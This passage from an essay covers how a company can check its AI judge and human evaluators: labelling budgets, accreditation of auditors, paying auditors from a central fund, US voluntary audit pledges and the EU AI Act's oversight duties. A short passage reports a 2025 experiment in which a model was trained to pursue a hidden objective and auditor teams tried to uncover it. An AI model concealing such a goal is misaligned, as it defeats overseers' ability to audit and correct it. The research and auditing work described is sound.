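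Suppose an adviser must catch at least 40 of the 50 wrong answers to pass. An adviser who catches 90 percent of errors will fail about 1 percent of the time. An adviser whose catch rate has dropped to 71 percent, as in the earlier hypothetical, will pass about 10 percent of the time. If the test had only 20 wrong answers and a pass mark of 16, the weaker adviser would pass 27 percent of the time.

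The company needs test cases whose answers it can verify without asking the same advisers, such as calculations, points settled by a court, or letters with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is right for fatigue but won't restore a lost skill, so the company should retest the adviser after a rest before choosing a response.

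The company should also keep a reserve of labels that people made without AI. For each label, it would record who made it and when, which marking guide and tax year applied, what tools the person could use, and whether anyone supervised the session. If today's advisers relabel 100 of these answers without seeing the old verdicts, the company can compare their verdicts with the earlier ones. The advisers must apply the tax law of the original year so that the company doesn't mistake a change in the rules for a change in skill.

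Evaluation records should show how labels were produced, because some labellers hand their work to AI. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a September report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded conversations for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Recording which tools labellers use would not stop a determined cheat, but supervising their sessions would make cheating harder.

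### How many people a quarterly check needs

Suppose the company wants to re-validate its judge every quarter under these assumptions:

- Advisers label 400 random answers, which measures the judge's specificity to within about 9 points at the error rates used earlier.
- A second adviser independently labels 100 of them.
- Advisers also label 100 estate letters, because the judge may do worse on those.
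- An ordinary answer takes six minutes, twice the earlier figure, because the adviser has to look up the law and note a reason. An estate letter takes 30.
- Someone checks 60 ordinary answers against the law. These include about 43 on which the judge and adviser would disagree, and 17 on which they agree.
- All this happens within two working weeks, and nobody does more than two hours a day.

| Work | Items a quarter | Minutes each | Hours a quarter | Hours a year |
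|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels on random answers | 400 | 6 | 40 | 160 |
| Second labels | 100 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| Estate letters | 100 | 30 | 50 | 200 |
| Checks against the law | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| **Total** | | | **120** | **480** |

The company needs 2,400 unaided labels a year. Requalification takes each adviser another ten hours. If a full-time adviser works 1,600 hours a year, the labeling and requalification together take about a third of one job. But one person can contribute only 20 hours in each two-week window, so the company needs six advisers, and three of them must be able to judge estate letters.

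The number depends heavily on the first assumption. Measuring specificity to within 5 points would take about 1,400 random answers a quarter and, with everything else unchanged, 11 advisers. Sampling extra answers that the company suspects are wrong, and reweighting the results, would take less work.

The obvious objection is cost. At $150 an hour, the six advisers' 540 hours would cost $81,000 a year. Marking all 120,000 of the year's answers by hand, at three minutes each, would take 6,000 hours, so the check costs 9 percent as much as having people mark everything. A firm with only 500 answers a month could read them all in 300 hours a year and would do better to skip the judge.

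### Newcomers and outsiders

If the six advisers stay for an average of eight years, the company has to replace one about every 16 months. If a newcomer takes three years to become competent, the company needs two or three trainees at any time, and more if some drop out.

These trainees would draft letters and mark answers on their own before comparing their work with the chatbot's and an experienced adviser's. Shen and Tamkin's hour-long programming experiment somewhat supports this approach, but it can't show that three years of paid training would produce good evaluators.

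The company also has a financial reason not to train anyone. The chatbot can do much of a trainee's work for less, and a competitor can hire the trainee afterwards. A professional body could spread the cost by charging every firm that uses such evaluators.

People from outside the company can also help it find out whether its staff are too lenient. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an output's approval should oversee it, and that employers remove targets that reward volume over scrutiny. The tax company could have outside advisers label part of each random sample. If they reject more answers than the staff do, the company can check the disputed answers against the law.

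Outside advisers should not work in isolation, though. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop expertise partly by consulting and disagreeing with colleagues, and that a confident AI system may discourage them from doing so. The paper does not test evaluators, but its argument is compatible with independent labelling, because advisers can record their verdicts alone and argue about them afterwards.

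### Who checks the auditors

An outside auditor must also be trusted, so hiring one extends the regress to institutions. In 2024, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the problem to the old joke that the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle. It discussed the proposed US AI Civil Rights Act, which would require independent audits of some AI systems but did not address who would audit the auditors. Another bill, the VET AI Act, would have NIST write specifications for outside evaluators.

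Older industries use accreditation. A laboratory that tests food for lead, for example, goes through roughly these steps:

1. It applies to an accreditation body to test for particular substances by particular methods.
2. Assessors compare its staff, equipment and procedures with an international standard, and watch it work.
3. It takes proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results.
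4. The accreditation body approves it for those tests only, and reassesses it regularly.

Accreditation bodies assess one another. A team from several countries visits a body, reviews its records and watches its assessors at work. If the body passes, the others recognise its accreditations. Each EU country has at most one national accreditation body, and EU law requires that body to undergo peer evaluation.

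The bodies that vouch for one another all belong to the same system, so their assurances are circular. Their checks can still catch one body's carelessness or favouritism, but they are a poor way to find a mistake that all the bodies share, such as a standard that leaves out an important danger. Proficiency tests help because the organiser can know the correct answer, such as how much lead is in a sample.

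Accreditation covers an auditor's competence, impartiality and methods within a stated scope, but it doesn't guarantee that any individual verdict is correct. Similarly, a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but not that its chatbot gives correct answers.

AI auditing has few of these safeguards. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, practitioners say the field has no shared rules on independence and no agreed standards for how much testing is enough. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, would start with accreditation, because clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Large companies tend to turn to a few well-known firms. The people interviewed sell these services and might gain from official recognition, but they are also admitting weaknesses in their own field.

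Proficiency tests could widen that small pool by letting unknown firms show their competence. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of auditors. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. An accreditation body could run similar tests with several planted faults, although passing would not prove that an auditor could find faults nobody had thought to plant.

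### Who pays the auditor

Some proposals would license the auditors. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. The government would set the outcomes these regulators must achieve and could withdraw their licences. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some legal protection.

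If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient verifier may win more business. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy for this conflict of interest with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent did.

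For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

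AI audits could easily copy the central fund and random assignment. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second auditor can measure smoke with an instrument but may have to rely on judgment to decide whether a model is safe.

### Audit deadlines and the duty of human oversight

The main US commitments are voluntary. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29 includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They also committed to minimum internal standards for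 their safety controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so audits may not remain voluntary.

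EU law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

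The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

| Kind of system | Rules apply from |
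|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as marking students' exams | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the rules will cover stand-alone systems on the market before the first date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private company's tax chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, so its human checks would depend on the company's policy.

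McClune objects that companies often rehire senior staff they had let go as contractors to oversee the software that replaced them, and that the systems penalise people who use their power to override. Such a person may fit the job description but be unable to stop anything. Banks similarly cites research in which human oversight often failed to prevent harm. These are good reasons not to accept a named overseer as proof of oversight, but they don't show that competent oversight is impossible.

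Articles 14 and 26 do not require organisations to measure their overseers' catch rate, and they set no minimum for it. A regulator or client could still ask for the overseers' results on planted errors, the time they have for each case, and what happened the last time one of them overruled the system. If the tax company's advisers caught 45 of 50 planted errors but managers released the letters anyway, the company would have to give the advisers the authority to hold letters back, since more training would not help.
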